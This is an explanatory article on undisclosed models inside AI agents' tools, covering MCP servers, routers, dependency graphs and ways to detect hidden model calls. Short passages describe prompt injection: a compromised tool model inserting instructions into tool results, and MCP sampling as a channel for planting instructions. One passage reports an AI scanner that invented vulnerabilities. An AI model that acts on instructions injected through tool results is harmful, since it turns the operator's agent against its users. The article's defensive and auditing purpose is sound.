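# Undisclosed models behind AI agents' tools: finding, testing and recording transitive dependencies

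## How an agent's tools come to depend on other models

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task in several steps by choosing and calling tools. A tool is a program or remote service, such as a web search or a document reader, and many tools contain AI models of their own. A company that deploys an agent usually picks the agent's main model with some care, but a document that a user gives to the agent may also pass through models inside the tools. Those models may be run by firms that the company has no contract with and may never have heard of. Anyone who has to vouch for such a system needs to know which models it uses, what data they receive and what happens when one of them changes or fails.

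The *operator* is the organisation that deploys the agent and chooses its tools. A *tool vendor* makes or runs a tool, and a *model provider* runs a model and answers requests to it. In programming, a transitive dependency is a software package that a program needs only because another package needs it. Similarly, a *transitive model dependency* is a model that the agent relies on only through something else it uses, such as a tool. It is a *hidden model* if nobody has told the operator which model it is.

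### One request, step by step

A language model by itself only produces text. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes how such a model uses tools. The model writes a call with suitable parameters, the surrounding software executes it, and the result may go back to the model in a further prompt. Google's *Focus on Agents*, a map of security risks, divides an agent in a similar way. A reasoning core of one or more models plans the work, and the agent uses tools, memory and retrieved content to carry it out. Google also lists optional auxiliary models, such as safety classifiers, and treats them as part of the AI supply chain.

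Agents commonly reach their tools through a *tool server*, a program that offers tools over a shared interface. The usual interface is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024. In its July 2026 release announcement, the MCP project reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

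In an invented example, an agent reviews contracts for a purchasing department. A user uploads a scanned supply contract, partly in German, and asks whether the liability clause departs from normal terms. The agent's software sends the question and descriptions of the available tools to the agent's model. The model writes a call to the document parser, a tool that turns page images into text, and the software sends that call to the parser vendor's tool server. Up to this point, the operator has chosen every component. The server's code then forwards the page images to a model provider's vision model, which the vendor pays for under its own account. The provider returns text, the server puts it in an ordinary tool result, and the agent's model reads the result and plans the next step.

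The translator adds a stage because its vendor sends the German clauses to a *router*, an intermediary that forwards model requests to one of several models or providers. This router picks one of three models for each request, so even the translator's vendor does not decide which model handles it.

The agent makes ten tool calls during the review. The web search uses one model to rank the pages it finds and another to summarise them. The memory store, where the agent looks up earlier contracts, uses an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that software can find passages with similar meaning.

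| Tool | Tool calls | Models that answer each call | Hidden model calls | Models that may be involved | Outside companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document parser | 3 | 1 vision model | 3 | 1 | 2 (vendor, provider) |
| Web search | 4 | 1 ranking model and 1 summarising model | 8 | 2 | 2 (vendor, one provider for both models) |
| Translator | 2 | 1 of 3 models, picked by a router | 2 | 3 | 5 (vendor, router company, 3 providers) |
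| Memory store | 1 | 1 embedding model | 1 | 1 | 2 (vendor, provider) |
| Total | 10 | | 14 | 7 | 11 |

These totals exclude the agent's own model. The *fan-out* of a user request is the number of further model calls it sets off, and the *hidden fan-out* is the part the operator cannot see, which here is all 14 calls. A single review uses five or six of the seven models, because its two translator calls can reach at most two of the three candidate models. The 11 companies are four tool vendors, one router company and six model providers.

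In practice, the number of hidden calls can vary. A parser need not use a model. LlamaParse, a document parser, has a "fast" tier that runs no AI model over the page, according to LlamaIndex's *Tiers*. The search company Tavily includes a model-written answer only if the caller sets a parameter to request one. In an agent, the caller is often the agent's model, which fills in the parameters as it writes the call. With a tool like this, the number of hidden calls can change from one run to the next while the operator's settings stay the same. Routers can also add calls. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models through one interface, has an automatic router in which a fast decision model rates each request before the system picks a model to answer it. If the translator's router worked that way, the 14 hidden calls would become 16.

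### Why the operator sees four tools

The operator's log of this review shows ten calls to four tools, with the parameters and result of each call, but it doesn't have to include any mention of a model. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lists the parts of a tool definition: a name, an optional title, a description, icons, input and output schemas, and optional annotations about the tool's behaviour. A result holds content, sometimes structured data, and an error flag. The format has no field for a model's name. A vendor can put one in the description, but the operator would have only the vendor's word for it.

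The protocol also lets a server notify the agent's software when its list of tools changes. If a vendor swaps the model behind a tool without changing the tool's entry in that list, the operator has no reason to expect a notification.

If the operator runs the tool server on its own machines, an engineer can read the code and see that it calls a model, though perhaps not where that call finally ends up. A customer cannot inspect how a remote server produces its responses. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) makes this point about malicious servers, but it also applies to honest ones.

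In ordinary software, package managers partly solve this problem by reading a project's declared dependencies and fetching them. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) examined how applications configure and use tool servers as dependencies. It found no equivalent layer in MCP, so each application manages its servers by its own conventions. Only 37.2% of the applications had a gate that blocks a tool call until someone approves it. Even with such a gate, a reviewer in the contract example would see a call to a parser but nothing about the vision model behind it.

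In *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent's dependencies are hard to list in advance because it picks up documents, services and tools while it runs, whereas developers of conventional software declare and fix its parts before release. This contrast is slightly overstated, since conventional programs also call remote services and the contract agent's operator can easily list its four tools. In this example, the hard part is identifying the models that the tools' vendors call.

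MCP had a feature, called *sampling*, that would have exposed those models. A tool that needed a model could have the agent's own software run the prompt. According to Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026), the tool's server sends its prompt with weights between 0 and 1 for cost, speed and intelligence, and may hint at a particular model. The agent's software makes the final choice of model and returns the answer with that model's name. The operator therefore controls access to the model and can log the call.

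The July 2026 version of the protocol deprecated sampling, which will keep working for at least twelve months. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling*, the guide for TypeScript developers, recommends that tool servers instead call a model provider directly, using their own API key (the secret code that identifies a paying customer). In *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, Van Gent (2026) gave complexity and low adoption as the reasons for the change, and added that direct calls give servers full control over which model they use. Van Gent also considered the change a security gain, because a server that can send prompts through the agent's software could use them to plant instructions or extract data.

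That argument holds for the channel it closes, but it doesn't cover the replacement, in which the vendor's machine makes calls that the operator could previously have logged or refused. The loss may be small in practice, because few agents' software ever supported sampling. Tools with models inside them were presumably already calling providers directly, and the deprecation made this common practice the official advice.

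### Three ways to depend on a model

The parser makes a *runtime call* to its vision model. It sends the user's pages to the company that runs the model, and it cannot finish without the model's output. If that company has an outage, the parser fails too, unless the parser's vendor has arranged a substitute.

With *routing*, the tool depends on a set of models and a rule for choosing among them. An OpenRouter customer can name a router in a request instead of a model, and a field in the response identifies the model that answered. Several providers may host the same model, and OpenRouter selects among them by factors including price, speed and availability, so the model's name does not identify the company that ran it. In the contract example, a router of this kind would return the model's name to the translator's vendor, and the operator would learn it only if the vendor passed it on.

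In *derivation*, a developer takes an existing model, trains it further and releases the result under a new name. For example, the coding tool Cursor's own model turned out to be built on the Chinese model Kimi. The tool sends no requests to the original model's maker when it runs, so derivation adds nothing to the 14 calls and leaves no trace in network traffic. The new model can still inherit the original's faults, and the original's licence may bind anyone who uses the new model. LlamaParse now runs on OCRia-1, which LlamaIndex describes as its own document model. The company's reference page doesn't list a base model, so it is unclear whether OCRia-1 has one.

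A single tool can involve all three. LlamaParse has an option that sorts a document's pages and routes each to a suitable tier. A model then reads the page at runtime, and that model may derive from another.

These models may also come from fewer sources than the number of tools suggests. The AI Agent Index, a survey of deployed agents hosted at MIT, found that most rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The survey covers agents rather than tools, but if tools follow the same pattern, the hidden models in two unrelated tools may well be closely related to each other or to the agent's own model.

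### Why vendors build tools this way

The three weights in a sampling request (cost, speed and intelligence) are also the usual commercial reasons for choosing one model over another. *RouteJudge* (2026) gives the standard case for routing, which is that sending easy requests to cheaper or faster models and hard ones to stronger models is more flexible than using one fixed model for everything.

The price of using LlamaParse depends heavily on which tier processes each page. LlamaIndex's *Introducing LlamaParse v2* lists the cheapest tier at 1 credit a page, the next at 3, and the most accurate at 45. At LlamaIndex's rate of $1.25 per thousand credits, a 60-page contract costs about 8 cents on the cheapest tier and $3.38 on the most accurate. If 50 of those pages are plain text and the sorting option sends them to the 3-credit tier, while keeping the other ten on the most accurate one, the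 contract costs 75 cents.

Research on routers also suggests that routing can save money. *LLMRank* (2025) reports a router whose answers were 1.8% lower in quality than those of GPT-4-1106, the strongest single model in the comparison, at nearly 12 times lower cost. GPT-4-1106 dates from 2023 and prices have changed considerably since, so the result is weaker evidence of how much routing saves now.

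Translation vendors put quality first. Localize's *Smart Select Expands AI Translation Engine Support with OpenAI and Claude* starts from the premise that no single model is best in every language, so the company's software picks one for each. Smartling routes text by content type, target language and other criteria, and advertises that this saves customers the time and cost of testing each provider. Both companies are describing products they sell, but the premise is plausible, and few operators would want to compare the models themselves.

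An agent may wait on several searches before its next step, so search speed matters. Tavily offers four search depths that trade relevance against delay. The search company Exa uses Gemini Flash, from Google's line of faster and cheaper models, to write its optional page summaries, according to Exa's *Contents Retrieval*.

### Three kinds of non-disclosure

None of these motives requires secrecy, but a vendor that wants to change models freely has little reason to advertise the current one. LlamaIndex has been open about wanting this freedom. In the first version of LlamaParse, customers chose among parsing modes and model providers, and LlamaIndex reports that many found the choice a burden. In the second version, they pick a tier and the company picks the models, which also lets it introduce new ones without any change to customers' code. Customers who want stability can fix a dated version,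 for which LlamaIndex promises to keep the same model, prompts and configuration, but they may still not know what the model is.

Sometimes vendors don't name the model behind a tool in their public documentation. Tavily says in its search reference that a language model writes the optional answer. The documented response includes the time taken, a request number and, if the caller asks, the credits used, but not the model's name. LlamaIndex describes the model that handles customers' custom prompts only as general-purpose. These omissions don't mean the vendors would refuse to name the models, and an operator who asks may get an answer. If not, the operator can seek a contract term that requires disclosure.

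Other vendors *name a list of candidates* without identifying the one used. Localize names OpenAI and Claude among the engines it draws on. Exa's "Gemini Flash" is in effect a shorter list, since it names a family with several versions. A list can also go out of date. Smartling, for example, tests new models as they appear and updates its selection when it finds a better one. An operator with a complete list can vet every candidate in advance, but needs a record of each call to tell which one translated a particular liability clause.

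The vendor may also not know which model its tool used. A translation company that lets a router choose the model, and does not store the model name that comes back, cannot identify the model months later when a customer disputes a translation. A vendor that builds on another company's tool may never have received the name. Pressing such a vendor harder does not help the operator. Either someone has to start keeping the record, or the operator has to ask the next company along the chain.

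## How far dependencies reach in package and tool ecosystems

An operator who traces the contract agent's translator to a router, and the router to three model providers, is following the arrows in a *dependency graph*. Each point in the graph is a component, such as a program, package or service, with an arrow to every other component it uses directly. Researchers have drawn these graphs for software packages, some with hundreds of thousands of points, and two of the measures they use also suit agents.

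A component's *trusted set* is everything it depends on, directly or indirectly. Its *reach* is the number of components that depend on it, directly or indirectly. Following the arrows forward from the component as far as they go gives the trusted set, and following them backward gives the reach. Neither includes the component itself.

### The contract review as a graph

This example assumes that each of the agent's four tools uses one model provider, and it leaves aside the translator's router for now. If the tools use four different providers, the graph has nine points: the agent, four tools and four providers. The agent trusts eight components, and each provider has a reach of 2, because one tool depends on it directly and the agent depends on it through that tool. If all four tools use the same provider, the graph has six points, the agent trusts five components, and the provider has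 a reach of 5.

| Component | Trusted set, separate providers | Reach, separate providers | Trusted set, shared provider | Reach, shared provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 8 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Each of the 4 tools | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each provider | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Total over all components | 12 | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Average per component | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The totals for trusted set and reach are equal in each version, because every case of one component depending on another adds one to both. Averages therefore don't show how concentrated the dependencies are. Here the average barely changes, while the highest reach rises from 2 to 5.

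A shared provider can make a review more or less reliable, depending on whether the agent can work around a missing tool. Suppose the agent uses four tools, and each provider is down 1% of the time, independently of the others. If the review needs every tool, it fails 3.9% of the time with four separate providers, but only 1% of the time with a shared one, because all four tools go down together. If the agent can work around one missing tool, the review fails only when two or more are down, which happens about 0.06% of the time with separate providers and still 1% of the time with a shared one.

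The operator's log lists the same four tools in both versions, so an operator who doesn't know the providers' names can't tell which graph applies. In the version with separate providers, adding back the router and the translator's two other providers brings the agent's trusted set to the same 11 companies as before. The count also depends on whether the graph's points are models or companies. For instance, the web search uses two models from one provider, so an outage there stops both, although a graph of models alone would show them as unrelated.

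### The npm study of 2019

The best-known package graph is that of npm, the main registry and installer for JavaScript packages. In *Small World with High Risks*, Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) built it without downloading or installing any packages, because npm's own metadata lists each release's declared dependencies. Their data, which ran to April 2018, covered 676,539 packages and 4,543,473 direct dependencies. They counted packages that a program needs to run and normally left out those that only its developers use.

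In 2018 an average package declared 2.8 direct dependencies, up from 1.3 in 2011. Anyone who installed an average package also trusted 79 others, any of which could run code on the user's machine during installation. Thirty-nine people, called *maintainers*, had the right to publish new versions of those packages.

Reach was very uneven. The five packages with the highest reach each had between 134,774 and 166,086 other packages depending on them, or 20% to 25% of the registry. A group of 20 maintainers could affect more than half of it. Attackers could also target packages with much lower reach. One attacker took over event-stream, which had a reach of only 5,466, by persuading its owner to share publishing rights. Another 1,165 packages had at least as much reach.

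Zimmermann and colleagues report an average reach of about 230 packages, but by their own definitions it should equal the average size of the trusted set, which is about 80. They may have computed the two averages over different sets of packages. This discrepancy doesn't affect the finding about concentration, which is based on the reach of the top packages, not the average.

### What later package studies add

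The npm figures don't generalise to other kinds of software. In *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, Arafat (2025) took 50 popular projects from each of ten package ecosystems and divided the number of indirect dependencies in each project by the number of direct ones. The average ratio was 24.70 for Maven (used for Java), 4.32 for npm, 0.97 for Cargo (Rust) and 0.32 for CocoaPods (Apple software). Arafat attributes the differences to Java developers tending to declare a few large frameworks that bring in many other packages, while Apple's system supplies most of what its developers need. The samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for Maven runs from 11.8 to 40.9, but the gap between the extremes is too wide to be chance. An ecosystem's design largely determines how far its dependencies spread, so there is no reason to expect a figure like 79 for agents' tools.

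How many dependencies a component has also depends on its position in the graph. Finished applications sit at the top and inherit everything below them. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) studied finished projects on GitHub as well as packages. The median project that used npm had 11 direct and 150 indirect dependencies in production, or 23 direct and 848 indirect with development tools included. An agent also sits at the top of the graph, so applications are a closer comparison for it than the average package.

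These figures don't show whether npm's trusted sets have grown since 2018. Arafat's average of 83.7 dependencies per npm project is close to the 2019 study's figure, but it isn't directly comparable because it covers popular packages and includes developers' tools. The later work is more useful for understanding what a dependency graph can miss or exaggerate.

A dependency graph of whole packages exaggerates a vulnerability's reach when a program depends on a package but never uses the faulty part. *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation*, a 2023 study of Maven, traced calls between individual functions and argued that such graphs greatly overestimate how many packages use vulnerable code. Dependency graphs of agents' tools have the same problem, since a search tool like Tavily's uses its model in only some calls.

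A dependency graph can also be incomplete. Reid and Kula (2025), in *Rethinking Reuse in Dependency Supply Chains*, traced the dependencies of the ten most depended-upon npm packages. The registry listed none for the code formatter prettier, although its source repository did. The package chalk, which colours terminal text, had copied its two dependencies into its own files in 2021 and so no longer declared any. The copied code still ran on every user's machine, but one user objected that npm would no longer warn about flaws in it. Similarly, when a vendor hosts a tool and calls a model from its own server, the graph omits the model, and users cannot find it by inspecting the files as chalk's users can.

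### What researchers have measured about tool servers

Research on tool servers began by trying to find out how many exist. For *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) built a program called MCPCrawler, which collected 17,630 listings from six online marketplaces for MCP software. After they removed placeholders, unmodified copies and abandoned projects, 8,401 valid listings remained, 8,060 for servers and 341 for client programs that connect to servers.

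Even the reduced number may be too high. Guo and colleagues report that 21.9% of the valid servers had been inactive for over a year, but MCP was less than ten months old when their crawl ended. Either the dates are wrong or some of these projects were never working MCP servers.

The study also found "dependency monocultures", in which many servers rely on the same few packages. Servers written in Java overwhelmingly use the Spring framework, so a serious flaw in Spring, like the one found in 2022, could affect most of them at once. But only 126 servers were written in Java. JavaScript and Python account for 93% of all servers, so a flaw in a package popular in either language would affect many more servers.

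Use of the servers is also concentrated. *MCP in Practice* (Rosenblat, Strauss and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,874 servers and found that the top ten had 45.7% of all their GitHub stars, which are bookmarks and only a rough sign of use. Downloads are concentrated too. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that servers published by registered companies offered about 5% of the 177,436 tools in the data but received 45 million of 78 million downloads.

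Later collections are larger. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) describes MCPZoo, the largest collection whose servers researchers have tried to run. It holds 64,611 distinct servers, more than half of which work well enough for live testing. The rise from about 8,000 servers in 2025 partly reflects growth, but each team also searched different places and applied different filters, so the totals can't be read as a trend.

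Chen and colleagues used the collection to test security scanners, programs that search servers for flaws. The scanners rated 96.89% of the servers as risky. When the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct, and different scanners often disagreed. Because one server can set off many alerts, the share of false alerts doesn't show how many servers are safe. But an operator can learn almost nothing from a "risky" label from such a scanner, because nearly every server gets one.

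Scanners that use AI models also raise false alarms. In *Hunt Them All*, the security company Trend Micro surveyed some 19,000 servers, and an AI agent flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second pass removed about 2,500 that were obviously invented. The company then gave a random sample of 2,287 of the rest to a different model, which accepted only 438, or 19%.

Better scanners would still miss most hidden models, because scanners generally examine code. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), which covers 10,121 servers and 90,200 tools, compares a new scanner with four others and includes only scanners that can work from a copy of the source code. Such a scanner, or an engineer reading the same code, could find the contract parser's call to another machine but not what happens on that machine.

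### The missing count of model calls

There appears to be no published count of tool servers that call models, though some certainly do. Rosenblat and colleagues mention Taskmaster, a server through which an agent can hand tasks to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Stein's examples include servers for ElevenLabs and MiniMax, companies that sell AI-generated speech and other media. But Stein sorts tools by whether they read data, reason about it or act on the world, so a document parser that contains a vision model would fall into the same group as one that doesn't.

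Guo and colleagues come closer to counting servers that call models. They scanned for code that makes network requests, and the scan matched over 2,700 servers, or about a third. The number that call models could be lower, because the scan also matches requests for things like weather forecasts, or higher, because it might miss servers that call a model through a provider's own software library.

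*MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) provides a dataset of 78,302 candidate servers with 662,693 declared package dependencies. Counting the servers that declare a model provider's library would give a rough estimate of how many use a model. The count would miss servers that contact a provider with plain web requests, as well as remote services whose code isn't public. It would also include servers that declare a library but never use it. Tounoussi and colleagues have not yet checked how many of the candidates are real servers, which adds further error.

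The same dataset could help measure how far dependencies reach. It contains 9,200 entries from public projects' configuration files, each naming a server that the project uses, and 5,975 of them are matched to a known server. The matches make it possible to count the public projects that depend directly on a given tool server. The dataset does not trace the path from a server to its models.

Hidden fan-out depends on how many servers call models, how often an agent uses each tool, and how many model calls each use triggers, so even a perfect count of those servers would not be enough to calculate it. Measuring it would require records of real requests from inside the vendors' systems. Nobody has measured it, so nobody can say whether 14 hidden calls for 10 tool calls, as in the contract review, is high or low.

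### How models differ from packages

Zimmermann and colleagues could read 4.5 million dependencies from npm's metadata because package authors have a practical reason to declare them. The installer fetches the dependencies a package declares, so a package that omits one it needs will usually fail on a new machine, and its author soon hears about it. A tool works just as well if its vendor never mentions its vision model, so the pressure to disclose the model has to come from customers, contracts or law.

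Installing a package copies its code to the user's machine, but installing a tool server often adds only a thin layer of code that forwards requests to a remote service. *From REST to MCP* (2025) examined 114 official servers and found that in 101 of them, some or all of the tools worked by calling the vendor's remote service. If the publisher disappears, a local copy keeps working, but a remote model stops at once.

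The remote service has one security advantage over an npm package, which runs with all the privileges of the program that uses it and can usually read files and open network connections. A compromised vision model in the contract example would receive only the pages that the parser sends. It could still do harm by altering a liability clause or inserting an instruction in the text it returns, because the agent's model would receive that text as an ordinary tool result and might act on it.

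An npm developer can record the exact version of every dependency, including the indirect ones, in a *lock file*. Each later installation then gets the same code until someone updates the file. A locked program also misses security fixes until then, and *Pinning Is Futile* argues that fixing versions in one's own project is not enough to stop supply chain attacks. But locking keeps the dependency graph stable, and registries keep old versions for later study. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) analysed 9,273 past versions of 515 servers, about 18 each. For remotely hosted servers, it used its own listings, collected at intervals.

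*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* points out that a conventional program's code determines when a library runs. In an agent, the language model chooses the tools and a router may choose the model behind them, so an arrow in the dependency graph often means only that one component may use another.

When the graph is used to find who might see confidential text, all three of the translator's possible providers belong in the trusted set, because each will probably receive some over many reviews. Having three providers also makes outages less likely. If each is down 1% of the time, independently, and the router always switches to one that works, all three are down together only one time in a million. The router then becomes the weak point, since every translation passes through it.

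Zimmermann and colleagues counted a package as vulnerable if there was a public warning about it and no fix yet. By that test, up to 40% of npm packages relied on vulnerable code. The test has a yes-or-no answer, so a program can apply it by comparing a list of dependencies with a list of warnings. Most faults in a model are statistical instead. If the parser's vision model drops the word "not" on one page in 500, the chance of at least one such error in a 60-page contract is about 11%. There may be no warning to look up and no patch that removes the problem. A new version might make fewer errors on printed pages but more on handwriting, so an operator has to measure the error rate on documents like its own.

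The graph also provides little evidence about whether such errors occur together. Models from separate providers can make the same mistakes, so using four providers may protect less against a misread clause than against an outage.

### Which lessons carry over

When dependencies are concentrated, a few checks can cover much of the risk. In npm, Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that vetting about 140 of more than 150,000 maintainers would halve the risk from compromised accounts, and that vetting the 1,500 most depended-upon packages would cut the average package's unvetted dependencies to a tenth. If the models inside tools also come from a few large providers, which seems likely though no one has measured it, an operator could cover much of its exposure by checking those few companies well. It makes sense to start with the provider that the largest number of the operator's own tools depend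 on. Public rankings of popular servers are less useful for this, because a provider that few other tools rely on may supply the model for every tool that one agent uses.

Small components deserve attention too. In 2016 the npm package left-pad, which was 11 lines long, was withdrawn by its developer. This broke many other packages, including Meta's React, which used left-pad only indirectly. An embedding model in a memory store is just as easy to overlook. If its provider retires it, the vendor may have to process every stored contract again with a new model, because different embedding models generally produce numbers that cannot be compared. Vendors can prepare by identifying the dependency beforehand and having a replacement ready. Rosenblat and colleagues propose that widely used tool servers list the outside services they depend on and what they fall back on if one becomes unavailable.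 Their aim was to keep the market open to competition, but such a list would also fill in much of the operator's dependency graph.

Ordinary package checks remain useful for the tool server's own code. A server that the operator runs is built from packages, and an attack on one of them can affect the server directly. The compromise of LiteLLM, a package for sending requests to models, showed this. An inventory of the server's packages may also include a model provider's library, which is a good first clue that the tool uses a model.

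## Finding the models behind an agent's tools

An operator can look for hidden models in five steps: list the agent's tools, read their code, watch their network traffic, read the vendors' documents and question the vendors. The evidence from these steps varies widely in strength, so it helps to label each dependency when it is found. A dependency is *observed* if the operator's staff saw it in code or traffic, *declared* if the vendor stated it, *inferred* if other evidence points to it, and *unknown* otherwise.

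In the contract-review example, suppose the memory store's tool server runs on the operator's own machines and the vendors host the other three tools.

### Listing the tools

A search for an agent's tools can start with its configuration, which may be spread across several files because applications that use MCP have their own conventions for managing servers. Developers can also write tools directly into an agent's code, and an agent may hand work to a second agent that has tools of its own. If a tool appears in the log of tool calls but not on the list of tools found, the search missed it. A tool that doesn't appear in the log still belongs on the list, because the agent may call it later.

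This step produces a list of the tools, their vendors and the addresses of any remote servers. It does not identify the models inside the tools, and the list goes out of date as soon as someone connects a new server or an existing server adds a tool.

### Reading the code

If a tool server runs on the operator's machines, an engineer can search its source code and its manifest, the file that lists the packages it needs. A model provider's library in the manifest is a first clue. A setting for an API key shows which company charges for the calls, and if the operator has to supply the key, the provider's usage records will show those calls. The most reliable clue is the web address where the code sends its requests. Many providers and routers accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a program can use OpenAI's library to reach a different company by changing the address.

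The engineer finds a provider's library and address in the memory store's code, along with a settings file containing the name of an embedding model. One server is easy to search by hand, but an operator with hundreds of agents will want *static analysis*, in which a program examines code without running it.

*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a static analyser for agents. Conventional analysers trace function calls, so they miss much of an agent's structure. Developers usually build agents with a framework, a library that connects models to tools, and declare those connections as settings rather than as ordinary function calls. AgentFlow has rules for 143 such declarations in five Python frameworks.

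It works in three stages:

1. It finds the declarations and traces each name back to its definition. If an agent's list of tools includes "send_email", for example, AgentFlow finds the code that defines the email tool. It records the results as simple facts, such as which model an agent uses and which tools it may call.
2. It joins the facts about each agent into a small graph.
3. It links the agents to each other wherever one can hand over a task, send a message or read memory that another has written.

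The result is an *agent dependency graph*. Its nodes are agents, prompts, models, capabilities (mostly tools), memory stores and control policies, such as a rule that a person must approve each email. Separate sets of links show which components belong together, where control can pass and where data can flow. To produce a bill of materials, AgentFlow follows the first set of links and lists everything each agent can reach. The graph shows what the program permits, not what it will do in a particular run.

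Wang and colleagues collected 5,399 Python projects from GitHub and compared AgentFlow with other programs on smaller samples of them. In a sample of 60 projects, AgentFlow found a median of 17 components and 28 links per project. Agent-Wiz found 4 components and no links. Agentic Radar found 2.5 components and 2 links, and failed on 29 projects.

In a second sample, of 100 projects, AgentFlow's bills of materials contained 1,008 links between components, compared with 22 for a program from Cisco. Its lead was much smaller for models, with 260 listed, compared with 236 and 201 for two simpler scanners. An operator who only wants the names of the models in its own code may therefore do nearly as well with a simple scanner, though AgentFlow also shows which agent uses which model. These counts include only what the programs reported, so they don't measure how many models all of the programs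 missed.

AgentFlow also flags agents in which text from a prompt could reach a dangerous tool. In a manual check of 100 of these warnings, 73 were correct. In a second check, of 100 agents that had powerful tools but triggered no warning, nine had risks that AgentFlow had missed. Most of the misses involved custom wrappers or tools that the agent's program attaches while it runs. AgentFlow could easily miss a call to a model in the same ways.

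A more basic limit is that AgentFlow's graph stops at an agent's tools. In the researchers' example, a short program with two agents, one agent has an email tool on a remote MCP server. The code describes the server with little more than a label and an address, and the graph shows nothing beyond the tool. AgentFlow doesn't look inside the code of local tools either. The contract agent's memory store would therefore be a single point in the graph, and the engineer would have to examine the server separately.

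*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) describes AgentSecGraph, a program that looks for sensitive operations, such as running a command, writing a file or calling an external tool. It then works backwards through the code to see whether input from the agent could influence each one. The paper illustrates the method with three tools that contain the same command. In the first, the agent's input reaches the command. The second replaces the input with a fixed value beforehand, and the third checks it against a list of permitted values. A search for hidden models needs the same distinction, because a call to a model provider in the code doesn't prove that a user's contract reaches it.

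Cui ran AgentSecGraph on 67 agent repositories, which took 51 minutes on a laptop, and identified 23,866 sensitive operations. The program found evidence that the agent's input could influence 41% of them. The rate was 84% for operations that write files but only 11% for calls to external tools. Cui warns that these rates don't measure how complete the program's findings are. Many of the external calls may not depend on the agent's input, or the analysis may fail to trace the connection. Either way, the method currently helps little with external tools, where most hidden models are likely to be. It also works less well for JavaScript, which is used to write many tool servers, than for Python.

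### Watching the traffic

Network traffic shows what a tool actually did, rather than what its code allows it to do. An engineer can record a local server's traffic by routing its connections through an intermediary called a *proxy*. Encryption hides the contents of each request, but the proxy can normally still record its destination, time and size. If the engineer can make the server trust the proxy's security certificate, the proxy can also record the contents, which usually include the name of the requested model.

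The memory store's traffic goes to the provider whose address was in the code, and the requests contain the model name from the settings file. The operator can now label both the embedding model and its provider as observed, although the traffic shows only which model the tool requested. To confirm that this model responded, the operator would need to test the responses.

A recording also covers only the calls made while it is running. If a tool sends one request in 50, at random, to a fallback model, a test with 60 requests has about a 30% chance of missing the fallback, and it takes 149 requests to bring that chance below 5%. Engineers can save time by provoking unusual behaviour. They can try poor scans, other languages and every optional parameter, or block the main provider's address and check which address the tool contacts next.

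*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Brown University, proposes combining the reading of code with control over what a tool does at run time. A static analyser first lists the tool's *effects*, such as reading files or opening network connections, and condenses them into a short description called a *synopsis*. In the paper's main example, a tool's official description mentions only that it writes a file, but the tool also sends usage statistics to an outside server. The synopsis shows that the file's content can influence what the tool sends.

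Analysis alone is too imprecise to decide which calls to allow. It can establish that a tool writes files, but not where, because each call specifies its own location. Adam and colleagues therefore ask the tool's developer to wrap every effect in a *sandbox*, a layer of code that checks the file or address against a policy and blocks anything the policy forbids. A second analysis confirms that no effect bypasses the sandboxes and that nothing in the tool's code can alter the policy. Before each call, the agent's software compares the synopsis with the user's policy and, if it allows the call, sends the tool a policy for that call.

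The researchers built a prototype for tool servers written in Rust and tried it on three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. The combination made the right decision in all six cases. Analysis alone stopped all three harmful versions but also blocked a harmless one, and a single fixed sandbox around the whole server was right in three of the six cases. The test was small, the researchers designed the scenarios themselves, and the prototype assumes that someone has already written a good policy. The approach could still help with hidden models, because the operator could allow the memory store to contact only one provider's address, and an attempt to use a second provider would fail visibly.

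This approach is much less practical for a remote tool. The vendor would have to add the sandboxes, supply the synopsis and set up *remote attestation*, in which special hardware proves that a server is running the code the analyser examined. A vendor willing to do all this would probably name its model if asked. The analysis also does not extend into outside web services, which the prototype can restrict only by domain name, so permission to contact a router's address would cover every model behind it.

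Remote tools are the main blind spot in all these technical methods. The parser vendor's request to its vision model never crosses the operator's network, so the operator can't detect it by improving its own monitoring.

### The base model of Cursor's Composer 2

A vendor's own traffic occasionally reveals information the vendor did not mean to disclose. Cursor, which makes the coding tool of the same name, launched its Composer 2 model on 19 March 2026. The announcement did not mention that Cursor had built the model by further training Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

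According to VentureBeat, a developer known as Fynn found this out within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a local proxy. One outgoing request contained a model identifier that included "kimi-k2p5-rl", where "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, a method of further training. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) instead credits Kimi employees with the discovery. Cursor confirmed the connection, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss".

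Later that month, Cursor's research team explained in *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) that it had selected Kimi K2.5 after comparing possible base models on coding knowledge and other criteria. Rush also named Kimi K2.5 on the company's blog, in *A technical report on Composer 2*. Cursor put the base model's share of the total computing at about a quarter, so Composer 2 is more than a renamed Kimi. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5, the successor to Composer 2, started from the same Kimi model. Cursor has not disclosed the data it used for Composer 2.5's additional training.

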